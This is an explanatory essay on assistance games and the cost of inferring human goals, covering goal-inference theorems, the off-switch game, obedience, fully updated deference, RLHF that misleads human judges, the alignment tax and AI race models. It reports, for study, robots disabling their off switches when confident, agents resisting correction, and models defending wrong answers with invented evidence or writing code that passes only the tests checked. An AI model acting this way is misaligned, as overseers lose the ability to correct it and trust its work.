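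Myers and colleagues proved that √E ≤ (β/e) × J for a sufficiently long horizon, where J is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, β is how reliably they act on their goals and e is about 2.718. More control (a higher E) therefore guarantees a higher minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person could reach any state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the particular goal someone has.

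They tested the method in Overcooked with simulated partners. The table shows average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Increases the person's control | Infers the reward | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The assistant that increases control performed best in every kitchen, while the one that infers the reward did no better than random in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third. The result suggests that this inference method failed, and it is weak evidence about how a stronger one, such as AssistanceZero, would compare.

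Keeping a person's options open can also conflict with what they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximised the couple's options might discourage them from having a child. Such an assistant does poorly when the person needs something specific, as does the robot in the paperclip game that hedges with the mixed batch.

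Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants. Their assistant learns to write the predictable part of a program and leave the next real decision to the programmer. They take existing programs, pick a point in each, and train the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability under a language model is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.6, the combined probabilities are 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.56, so the assistant learns to stop after the third token.

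In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained version of the same model with a limit on suggestion length. This assistant made 208 suggestions per person, and people accepted 8.1% of them. The untrained version made 333, and people accepted 6.2%. That is about 17 accepted suggestions against 21, and this assistant's suggestions were about half as long, so the programmers probably got less code from the assistant they preferred. All the tasks were competition problems, where the goal is much clearer than in most programming work.

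### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a chatbot in an assistance game. Each message would be an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the user cannot see, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user would miss.

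AssistanceZero is hard to apply to requests in ordinary language, because its goal head needs a fixed list of possibilities for each position and such requests have none. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the list during the conversation. It proposes goals the user might have, removes those that no longer seem likely or relevant, and ranks the rest.

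*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for when to ask. Its program, REVOIR, describes several possible intentions in words and gives each a weight. It simulates the answers to a question and asks only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the trouble to the user. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone is happy with dairy milk and a 40% chance that they avoid it. Asking first raises the chance of satisfying them from 60% to 100%, a gain of 0.4 minus the trouble of asking. If oat milk would suit them either way, asking has no benefit.

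REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks in which a language model plays a user with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The users were new to the assistants.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied (%) | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Told the preferences | 65.5 | 0 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56.0 | 2.0 |
| Asks at every opportunity | 50.8 | 22.4 |
| Trained to ask questions | 42.9 | 9.5 |
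| Never asks | 28.6 | 0 |

Having to infer the goal lowered the score by 9.5 points, from 65.5 to 56.0. Asking two well-chosen questions recovered about three quarters of the 36.9-point gap between the assistant that never asks and the one that knows the preferences. The assistant that knew every preference failed to satisfy a third of them, so poor planning lowered the score more than having to infer the goal did. The true loss from inferring the goal may be larger than 9.5 points, because the assistant that knew the preferences did not use REVOIR's planner and might have scored higher with it.

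In a second test, on ambiguous questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers scored higher, with some reasoning allowed, than the methods that asked users what they meant. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model listed the actors from four versions of the film. The scoring did not penalise length, so it could cover every interpretation without losing points.

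## What happens when the agent's model of the human is wrong

In the Minecraft game, assistants trained with unrealistic simulated humans helped least. More training would not have fixed this, because they were learning to help humans who didn't behave like real people. Whether more data reduces the capability lost to goal inference depends on the agent's model of the human. If the model is right, more observations bring the agent closer to what the person wants, but if it is wrong, they can make the agent more certain of a mistake.

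Suppose a cooking robot infers from a person's choices whether they prefer salad or chips. It starts with even odds and assumes that people choose what they prefer 70% of the time. This person prefers salad, but out of habit they choose chips 60% of the time. Each choice of chips multiplies the robot's odds for chips by 0.7/0.3, and each choice of salad divides them by the same number. After six meals of chips and four of salad, the odds for chips are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. After a hundred meals in the same proportion, they are (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to 1.

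With a correct model, the robot would draw the opposite conclusion from the same meals. Suppose it knew that people with this habit choose chips 60% of the time if they want salad and 90% of the time if they want chips. After the first ten meals, it would multiply its odds for chips by (0.9/0.6)⁶ × (0.1/0.4)⁴ = 0.044 and be 96% sure that the person wants salad.

### Goals and irrationality

The robot could try to learn the person's habits as well as their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and habits. An observer sees only the policy

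π = p(R)

and has to work out R from it. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. So no behaviour rules out any goal.

Watching the person for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. But if the person is perfectly rational, watching them in other tasks can remove most of the ambiguity about their goals.

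An agent that is wrong about the person's goal can lose a lot of reward. Suppose that under some goal R the best policy earns 10, the worst earns −10 and the agent's policy earns v. Compared with the best policy, the agent loses 10 − v if the person's goal is R, and 10 + v if it is the opposite, −R. These losses add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Whatever the agent does, there is a goal under which its loss is at least half the maximum of 20.

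When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the goal. By this measure, some of the best explanations are absurd, such as that the person has no goals, or that they want to do exactly what they do at every moment. These explanations are short because they need little more than a description of the person's behaviour, which any explanation has to contain in some form.

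A realistic explanation also has to record which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that this makes realistic explanations longer.

They did prove that simplicity cannot tell a goal from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that pursues the reverse of whatever goal it receives, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

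−p(−R) = p(R)

because the two reversals cancel. Someone who always takes milk in their coffee may like milk and choose well, or may dislike milk and reliably choose what they dislike. The two programs differ by a couple of minus signs, so they have about the same length. A robot that accepted the wrong one would try to keep milk away from a person who likes it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less artificial example. Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards could beat it. Bob is betting as if he held that pair. Alice calls, matching his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

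The online post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the two explanations of Alice's behavior to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will change the theories' relative probability, and either works equally well for making predictions. But the choice of explanation matters for an assistant, which would help Alice win under one and help her lose under the other.

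### Assumptions, other feedback and questions

People infer each other's goals all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions were not learned from observation alone. An agent would need such assumptions too. Their theorem therefore rules out inferring goals without any assumptions about psychology, but it doesn't show how detailed those assumptions have to be.

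An agent with a wrong model of people can still learn which policies are best, under a fairly weak assumption. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves this for an agent that learns from unlimited data using the standard noisy human model, when real people behave differently. The assumption is that, in every situation, people choose the best action more often than any other. They can choose the other actions with any frequency above zero. The person who wants salad fails this condition, because their most common choice is not the one they want.

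The agent may still rank the other options wrongly. Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then water. They choose tea 50% of the time, water 30% because the tap is close, and coffee 20%. The agent correctly infers that tea is best but ranks water above coffee. This error does no harm as long as tea is available. To recover the full ranking of policies, the agent needs people's choices to follow the model's formula exactly, although the agent can be wrong about β, the reliability of their choices. If the model assumes perfect rationality, it has to be exactly right.

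Another reply is to ask people what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because answering a question is behaviour too, and a strange enough planner could make someone say the opposite of what they want. But it is safer to assume that people answer simple questions honestly than that they always eat what they wish they ate.

Suppose the cooking robot considers two explanations: the person wants chips but often picks something else, or wants salad but often picks chips out of habit. Under both, the person picks chips 60% of the time, so watching more meals doesn't change the odds between them. If the odds start even and the person then says they want salad, the odds become 4 to 1 for salad, assuming such statements are right 80% of the time. The original robot never considered habits, so after a hundred meals and the same statement, its odds would still be 5.7 million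 to 1 for chips. A second kind of feedback therefore helps much more if the agent is also uncertain about its model of the human.

An agent can also avoid modelling how mistakes arise by using stated limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. Kim and colleagues, who take this approach, proved that two common alternatives, one based on noisy choice and one on ranking the demonstrators, can have a fixed error even when a mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is arbitrarily close to the best. In those cases, their own method's error shrinks towards zero if the limits are correct.

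### Small errors in the model

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that a small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred goal. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order.

They proved that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can lead to a very large error on this scale for any continuous human model, where small changes to the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. For example, if tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee to someone and β is 1, the standard model predicts that they choose tea 50.25% of the time. If coffee is worth 0.01 more, it predicts 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, which the scale counts as the largest possible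 difference. A weakness of the scale is that it ignores how much is at stake, since someone who barely prefers tea loses almost nothing by getting coffee.

A slightly wrong discount factor can also cause a large error. Suppose that entering a room gives a reward of 900 and leaving it one step later gives a penalty of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty is discounted to 900 on entry, so the two cancel. An agent that assumes 0.90 can add this pair of rewards to any goal without changing the behaviour it predicts, so it cannot tell whether the pair is part of the person's goal. If the person's discount factor is 0.91, the penalty is discounted to 910, and each visit to the room has a net value of −10. An agent that had included the pair and then planned with 0.91 would avoid the room for no good reason.

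Because the bonus can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny mistake in the discount factor can cause a large error. Skalse and Abate proved that the resulting difference can reach about 0.5 on their scale, and that the same happens if the agent is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

These are worst cases, and few people have goals like paying 1,000 to leave a room. Skalse and Abate suggest having the agent consider only plausible goals, which might avoid the problem, but they point out that the person's real goal must be among them. They also suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.

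### People who are still learning what they like

People often don't know what they want until they have tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) tests what happens when a robot ignores this. In its game there are four options, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise nothing. Neither player knows the probabilities. In each of 50 rounds, the human suggests an option, and the robot then chooses one, which may be different. Only the human sees the reward.

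Chan and colleagues simulated humans who each followed one of five learning strategies. They used RL to train a robot to help each kind of human, and another robot to help a human who already knows the probabilities and picks the best option about 90% of the time. They then paired each robot with every kind of human. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward over the 50 rounds, compared with the human playing alone.

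| How the simulated human chooses | Robot knows the strategy | Robot assumes near-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid, switches after one that didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
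| Follows a nearly ideal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that knew how the human was learning helped all four weaker learners. The fifth, a nearly ideal learner, had little to gain and did slightly worse with the robot, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. A robot that assumed the human chose near-optimally left four of the five learners worse off than they were with no robot. It could have avoided this by always copying the human's suggestion, so the loss came from overruling people on the basis of a wrong model.

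A robot that assumes people choose near-optimally treats their early experiments as settled preferences. Suppose someone tries two cafés, gets a bad coffee at the better one and goes to the other from then on. A robot that books whichever café they have suggested most often will never send them back to the better one. Chan and colleagues proved that a pair like this can get stuck on the worse option permanently. In a separate test, they showed a robot that assumed near-optimal choice five of the human's choices. For three of the five human learning strategies tested, the robot then gave the true payoffs a lower probability than it had before seeing any choices.

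The robot can instead try each option now and then on the human's behalf and otherwise choose what the human suggests most often. This finds the best option in the long run if the human usually suggests the one with the best record so far.

The people who are easiest for a robot to help are not always the best at choosing on their own. If someone repeats an option only after it gives a reward, the robot can infer the result of every round from their next suggestion. With the robot's help, this poor strategy earned 3.5 less reward than always picking the best option would have, while the best strategy without help earned 3.2 less.

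The human model also doesn't have to be exact. A robot trained to help the learner in the table's first row helped that learner and improved the results of all four weaker ones, but no other robot helped the first-row learner. The learners were simple programs, and real people may learn differently from all of them.

### Judges with a lasting bias

Agents that learn from comparisons have the same problem when the judges are biased. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* shows how the loss grows with the bias. In each of K episodes, the agent makes one attempt at a task, and M judges compare it with a reference attempt. Let p*ₖ be the probability that an ideal judge prefers the agent's attempt in episode k, and let pₖᵐ be the same probability for judge m. Each judge's total deviation over all the episodes is limited to ω:

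Σₖ | pₖᵐ − p*ₖ | ≤ ω

The paper gives an algorithm whose total loss, leaving out factors that depend on the task, is at most on the order of

√(K/M) + ω

The loss is how much less often an ideal judge would prefer the agent's attempts than the best policy's. The √(K/M) term comes from randomness in the judges' answers, and the ω term comes from their bias. Dividing the total by K gives the loss per episode, which the table shows for judges whose probabilities are off by 0.05 on average, so that ω = 0.05K.

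| Episodes | Judges | Loss per episode from chance | Loss per episode from bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

More episodes and more judges remove the loss from chance but leave the loss from bias unchanged. If the judges' errors became rarer over time, so that ω grew more slowly than K, the average loss would fall to zero.

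No algorithm can avoid the ω term in the worst case. Suppose an ideal judge would prefer one of two actions to the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but the actual judges answer by tossing a coin. They deviate from the ideal by at most ω/K per episode, which is within the limit, and their answers contain no information about which action is better. On average, the agent will choose the worse action half the time and lose about ω/2 in total.

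Agents that treat biased answers as unbiased can do much worse, losing up to about ω√K, where ω measures the judges' bias and K is the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes, four judges and ω = 10, they can lose up to about 1,000, while the paper's algorithm loses about 60. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about, where a small bias can do the most damage. But it needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and its guarantee fails if the judges are more biased than that. Someone who knew exactly how biased the judges were could often correct for it.

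### Approval without correctness

If judges make predictable mistakes, an agent may learn to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. They trained each model by RLHF, then gave people three minutes per question and ten minutes per program to judge whether its outputs were correct.

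The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The programming task had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so its reward imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, people usually ran two or three simple tests, so training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

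| Result | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| People's error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| People's error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the reading task with the specific reward, people were wrong more often than chance after the model was trained. They accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before its training and 65.1% afterwards. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated both figures only on questions that the model got wrong both times.

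The reading models learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The programming model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the tests people tried, and its code became harder to read. Both effects follow from training on a reward that rises when an output looks right, although nobody had rewarded the programming model for misleading people.

The models were small and the judges had little time. The programming result also depends on a reward that the researchers used to imitate human checking, although it matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched each other. More careful judges would probably have caught more of the errors. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would not have helped, because the reward would still have favoured answers that look right.

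### A wrong human model or a wrong reward

Standard RL with a faulty proxy reward also has an error that more data does not remove. Armstrong and Mindermann show that knowing nothing about a person's planner is equivalent to receiving a reward signal that may be corrupted in any way. In practice, designers know something about both the planner and the corruption, so the comparison depends on which error is larger.

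The paperclip game gives a simple rule. Suppose a share q of people begin by making the item they want less, perhaps because its materials are closer. A robot that takes every first move at face value earns an average of 67.5 from the people it reads correctly and 22.5 from those it misreads, or

67.5 − 45q

overall. A robot whose written reward counts only paperclips earns the same 67.5 from people who prefer paperclips and 22.5 from those who prefer staples. If a share s prefers staples, it averages

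67.5 − 45s

The written reward is therefore better when s is smaller than q, that is, when it is wrong about fewer people than the human model is. If 5% of people prefer staples and the robot misreads 20%, the written reward earns 65.25 and inference earns 58.5. If half of people prefer staples, the written reward earns 45.

When everyone wants the same thing and a program can check it, as in Go or formal proofs, s is close to zero and inferring the goal can only do worse than a written reward. Wen and colleagues' programming task is similar, because training on all the available tests would have rewarded correct programs directly. A written reward does worse when people want different things or when designers leave out something that matters, while a model of the human does worse when people act against their own goals or judge work they cannot check.

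Errors in an inferred reward can also be harder to notice than errors in a hand-written one. A reader can see what is missing from a formula that counts only paperclips. An error in an inferred reward may be hidden in a neural network, and the people who evaluate the results may have the same blind spots as the people whose judgements trained it.

An inferring agent has one protection that an agent with a fixed reward lacks. If the robot knew how often it misread people, it would make the mixed batch whenever q was between about 0.39 and 0.61, and would never average less than 50. To do this, it must be uncertain about its human model as well as about the goal.

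## What the cost means for the choice between capability and safety

An agent that is unsure what people want can lose reward, as the earlier sections showed, but the same uncertainty gives it a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this in a model with one robot, one human and one off switch.

### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

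The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value U might take. The robot can disable its off switch and act, which earns U, or switch itself off, which earns 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

A robot that does not wait earns max(E[U], 0) at best, because it acts if the action looks good on average and otherwise switches itself off. If it waits, a human who never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive, so the robot earns E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so

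E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

and waiting never does worse.

Suppose an action's utility U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting without knowing U earns 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting for a perfect human earns 9, because the human blocks the bad case. A robot that knew U would also earn 9 by acting alone, so it would gain nothing by waiting. The 2 points lost by acting on a guess are therefore both the goal-inference cost and the value of the human's veto.

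People also press the wrong button. If the human errs 10% of the time, a good action goes ahead nine times in ten and a bad one once in ten, so waiting earns 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 2 = 7.9, compared with 7 for acting. But if the interruption lowers the payoff by 1, waiting earns 6.9, and the robot does better to disable the switch and act. Even without that loss, acting is better once the human errs more than 2/11 of the time, or about 18%.

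The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's competence. The table shows the average reward when asking is free.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acts at once | Waits, human never errs | Waits, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

Somewhere just below 95%, the robot stops waiting for the fallible human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean m and variance σ²:

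gain from waiting = σ² × E[slope] − |m| × Pr(correction)

The slope is how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, so it is high for a human who responds to what is at stake. In a correction, the human overrules the robot's best guess. With a perfect human, a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9, as in the example, the gain is 1.12. Halving the standard deviation cuts the gain to 0.12.

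A standard RL agent that takes its reward as known has no such reason to wait. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone switches it off. An agent that maximises a frozen reward model also has no such reason, even though the reward came from people. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the robot has to estimate the human's preferences from a message. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human is less rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

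### What obedience costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Because the car can choose the right action and the toddler can't, a big red off button on the back seat would make the trip more dangerous.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a long series of orders and may disobey them. They define its autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns over following every order:

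Δ = E[ R(robot's action) − R(human's order) ]

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0, so it can never do better than its orders. Suppose the best action is worth 10, and a person orders that action four times in five and otherwise orders one worth 2. An obedient robot earns 8.4 on average, while a robot that has worked out the person's goal earns 10 by disobeying one order in five.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average belief about the goal, never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two do equally well only if the human always gives the best order. The less rational the human, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but that gain takes longer to reach because the orders are noisier evidence of the goal.

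The proof assumes that the robot has the right list of features, meaning the things the person might care about. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot whose model left some features out could earn less than an obedient one. It was also less obedient than it should have been, because some of the orders didn't fit any goal it could represent. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still eventually earned more than it would have by following every order.

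Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, while fitting a goal to each one separately and checking whether that goal would lead to the ordered action. A robot with a complete list of features should find such a goal for nearly every order. If it often fails, its list is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

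Obedience protects against errors in the robot's model of people, but the more often people give bad orders, the more it reduces the robot's performance.

A robot may also know things that the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that a robot helping a perfectly rational human then sometimes does best to avoid shutdown. For instance, a programming assistant may have seen test results showing that a strange-looking change is safe, and expect the user to block it. Giving the robot and the human more information never lowers their shared reward, but letting them communicate through a limited channel can unexpectedly make the robot defer less. From the outside, a robot with good private reasons for avoiding shutdown looks the same as one that has misunderstood its user.

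### An agent that has learned enough

The table of rewards suggests a more basic objection. As the robot learns, it loses less reward from having to infer the goal, but it also has less reason to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that has learned everything it can about human preferences gains nothing more from a human veto, and if its conclusions are wrong, it will resist correction like any agent with a fixed goal.

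A robot may prefer to disable its switch while it is still uncertain about the human's goal. Suppose the robot in the example can disable the switch, study the person until it knows U, and then decide, and that studying reduces what it earns by 0.5. It earns 8.5 this way, which is more than the 7.9 it earns by deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time. In the game studied by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can learn about the goal only from the human's decision about the switch, which they call an important limitation.

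The person is also better off if the study is accurate, but a wrong answer is dangerous. If the robot becomes sure that U is +10 when it is really −20, it will treat any attempt to stop it as a mistake, and the person will lose 20 instead of nothing.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer reaches for the off switch, which rules out blue. If the AI then guesses between the other two, it is right half the time. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they really want, which may well satisfy the AI's goal better than a guess. This argument for allowing shutdown is stronger when the AI is choosing among a million possibilities. But the AI could also resist,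 find out that people like red, and fill the universe with red paperclips, even though what people actually want was never among the possibilities it considered.

Russell replied that such an AI could exist only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. An agent with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. A small error might also be tolerable, since an AI that pursued a slightly wrong goal and delivered 99.9% of what people could have had would still do far better for them than they could alone.

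Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. An agent that foresees this point has a reason to protect itself now. Yudkowsky claims that every rule we can currently write down for learning human values would leave that average far from what humans actually value.

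Alexander concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. The cooking robot that ignored habits shows that this can happen without exotic goals, since it became almost certain of the wrong food and would have had little reason to ask. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't reveal such a mistake. This supports Yudkowsky on how deference can disappear, but it doesn't show that the resulting goal would be disastrous. That depends on how wrong the model is and how much power the agent has.

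Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered keeping the agent permanently unsure, and found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value. In the example, suppose asking reduces the payoff by 1 and designers make the robot believe that the action is good with probability 0.6, when the true probability is 0.9. The robot always asks and earns 6.9 instead of 7, so the human can always veto the action at little loss. But if they make it believe the probability is 0.1, it expects to lose by asking, switches itself off and earns nothing. The loss of value is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

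### The alignment tax

A developer deciding how much of this to accept faces the alignment tax, the extra cost of a safe system. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives an exact definition for models that reason at length before they answer. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, the change is

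Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop.

The goal-inference cost differs from the alignment tax because it counts everything the person wants, including safety. An assistant that checks before deleting files may finish fewer tasks per hour, which is an alignment tax, but still leave its owner better off. Preference training can also make a model more useful than its base model, which would make the alignment tax negative.

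It also matters whether a drawback occurs once, in training, or every time the model is used. The developer pays once for extra human judgements or the longer training steps of Cai and colleagues' method, while questions to the user, slower answers and lower scores recur with every request. In an invented example, a developer might spend an extra $20 million to train a safer model that also costs one cent more per request. At a billion requests a day, that adds $10 million every day.

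### How large the tax is on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that even brief safety training can cause a large loss of capability. They trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length, on 1,000 harmful requests with suitable responses. They used two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, which paired each request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contained long chains of reasoning. On eight H200 chips, training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain.

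Accuracy in the table is the average score on a mathematics competition, a set of mathematics problems and a graduate-level science test. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
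| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it also removed more than the whole gain from reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers, with a loss of 7 points. Its results varied for two other models. On the science test, a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 lost only 1 point with SafeChain, perhaps because models in the R1 family wrote the SafeChain examples. Another model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, with its harmful score rising slightly from 29.5 to 30.5.

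Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. A later review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), makes the loss part of its definition, under which safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. But the loss seems to depend more on the method used. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports a method that greatly reduced successful attacks on two models while their average scores on general tests moved from 71.7 to 71.4 and from 68.9 to 69.2. In the same experiments, a rival method, W-DOOR, cut the scores of two other models from about 64 each to 34 and 38.

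When a model decides whether a request is safe seems to matter too. Some reasoning models reliably refuse harmful requests when they answer directly, but do so much less reliably when they reason first. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models to make this decision before they reason, and reports reasoning scores comparable to those of the original models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that one must fall as the other rises.

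These experiments concern safety training in general, not goal inference. They mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests, and none made a model uncertain about what its user wanted. The nearest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, whose study is described in the 2025 survey. They found that RLHF, which does infer a reward from people, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models reduced this loss the most but did not remove it. The best figures for goal inference itself are the gaps of zero to ten points between agents that inferred a reward and agents given a verified one.

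### How a small cost becomes pressure

Ten points may sound affordable, but a developer that pays for safety competes with others that may not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score

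c − s

wins. Its AI is then a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. It also wins with a slightly more dangerous AI, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

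s = μ / (en)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

For example, take five bitter rivals, with e = 1 and μ = 4, so that full safety reduces a team's capability by a quarter of the range between the weakest and the strongest possible team. If all five are fully safe, each wins a fifth of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.2. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins 22.5% of the time, which raises its expected payoff slightly, to 0.225 × 0.9 = 0.2025. Every team has the same reason to cut, and the cuts continue until s = 4/5. At that point no team has an advantage, each has an expected payoff of 0.16, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

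| Full safety costs this share of the capability range | Two rivals, e = 1 | Five rivals, e = 1 | Five rivals, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (μ = 1) | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Half (μ = 2) | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| A quarter (μ = 4) | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| A tenth (μ = 10) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

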